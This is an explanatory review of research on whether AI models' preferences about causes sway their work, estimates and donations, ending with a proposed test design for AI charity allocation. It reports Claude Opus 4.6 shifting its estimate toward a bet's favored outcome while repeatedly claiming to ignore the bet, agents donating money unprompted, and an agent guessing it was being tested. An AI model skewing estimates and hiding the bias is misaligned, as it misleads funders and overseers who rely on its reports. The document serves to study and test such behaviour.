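Even a stable preference may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) identified which outcomes each of seven models preferred, such as saving lives in one country rather than another. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told each one that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing what was at stake.

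Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a less preferred one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, since work they produced after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of the time. These results on effort are reassuring, but Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models gave donation advice that followed their own preferences.

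A model's preferences can also affect its estimates, which is a more serious problem for charity research. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted at least somewhat towards the side that helped the good cause.

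In one run, a donation would go to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. Its first estimate was 54 million, and it kept lowering its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest estimate. Qwen models often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause.

An AI system that estimates whether a program clears a funding bar is in a similar position, since its estimate determines who gets the money. If it adjusts its assumptions in the same way, a person reading its reasoning may find only assurances that the estimate is unbiased. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient.

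The two studies used different stakes, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's. Betley and colleagues' bet set a good cause against a bad one, while Zhou and Ackerman mostly compared saving one group with saving another. When Zhou and Ackerman tied winning to a harmful cause, the models did worse work.

Games provide more evidence that stated concern and actual choices can differ. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering direct questions than when playing strategic games. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, studied a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Some models made generous offers, but their reasoning referred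 to the risk of refusal. Poor people can rarely make a donor lose anything by refusing aid, so generosity in this game is weak evidence of generosity in aid.

### Agents with real money

When Cesarano and colleagues gave eleven agents $5 each, seven refused to spend it and one stalled. The other three gave to charity, although nobody had suggested it. They chose the Wikimedia Foundation, Doctors Without Borders, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends digital rights.

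Two of the donors were the same ChatGPT agent under different conditions. With its memory of the user, a security researcher, it chose the digital rights group because that suited his field. Without the memory, it chose Doctors Without Borders. Neither explanation mentioned cost-effectiveness. With only one trial per condition, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that an agent may spend money on what it thinks its user would like. Another agent, Claude Code, found a draft of the paper in its working folder and guessed that it was part of an experiment.

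AI Village, a project in which agents work together on open-ended goals, has twice had agents raise money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that in 2025 they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium. Both groups run programs that GiveWell has funded. On the JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International*, the agents appealed to cost-effectiveness, saying that vitamin A supplements can save a child's life for $3,500.

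In 2026, newer agents chose Doctors Without Borders and raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote that emergency medical care was among the highest-impact uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis". An agent can use the vocabulary of effective altruism (EA) without comparing what different charities achieve per dollar, so a tester should check the comparison itself.

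The totals are weak evidence of the agents' ability. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to weaker public interest. Most donors in 2025 had been following the agents' progress. That year, people could also join the agents' chat and may have influenced their choices, but the chat was closed to humans in 2026.

A model's choice of charity may matter less if donors ignore its advice. In a preregistered experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI adviser, £28.30 after talking to a human one and £30.40 with no advice. The differences weren't statistically significant. But the experiment measured how much people gave, and an adviser could direct the same amount to a much better or worse charity.

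### A better test

None of these studies combined real charities, reliable cost figures and real money. A tester could start with programs that GiveWell has rated very differently, such as the malaria medicine in Chad at 16 and cash transfers at 3 to 4. The tester should hide the charities' names in half the trials, because a model may remember which ones GiveWell recommends. In some hypothetical trials, the tester could also swap the ratings to check whether the model is going by reputation and still funds the famous charity.

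The test should also present the model with the same decisions under different mandates. One mandate could tell it to avert as many deaths as possible, and another to give double weight to the remote district. In the example with a remote cost of $8,000, the money should move to the remote district under the second mandate. Whether the model follows the mandate matters more to a funder than how it weighs fairness by default, which should affect the result only where the mandate doesn't settle the choice.

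To check whether wording affects a model's allocation, a tester can present the same facts as a donor's message, a spreadsheet and a grant application, and change the order of the options. Some versions should include a personal story, since the experiments with Rokia suggest that a description of one child can attract more money than statistics. The tester should first repeat each prompt to see how much the answers vary by chance. If malaria medicine gets 70 percent of the money in one format and 40 percent in another, and repeated runs of the same prompt differ by only a few points, the format is changing the decision.

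To compare treatment by race, gender or disability, testers should hide the matching applications among ordinary ones and put each version in a separate conversation. Detecting small gaps takes many trials. If payments to similar applicants have a standard deviation of $1,000, a tester needs about 1,070 applications in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a $121 gap in average payments, and about 12,100 in each group for a $36 gap.

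The tester should check the model's estimates separately from its choices. In one set of runs, a high estimate of the deaths a program averts would send money to that program, and in another it would send the money elsewhere. The average estimate should be the same in both sets. The tester can also ask the model in a fresh conversation which principle it would follow, and compare the answer with the choices it made.

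Finally, some of the money should be real. The tester could tell the model, truthfully, that a random one in 20 of its decisions will be carried out. With 200 decisions of $1,000 each, this would cost about $10,000, all of it going to charity. A matching set of hypothetical decisions would show whether the model behaves differently when told that no money is at stake. In a few cases the model should make the payment itself, because a good choice doesn't help anyone if the model fails to complete the donation.
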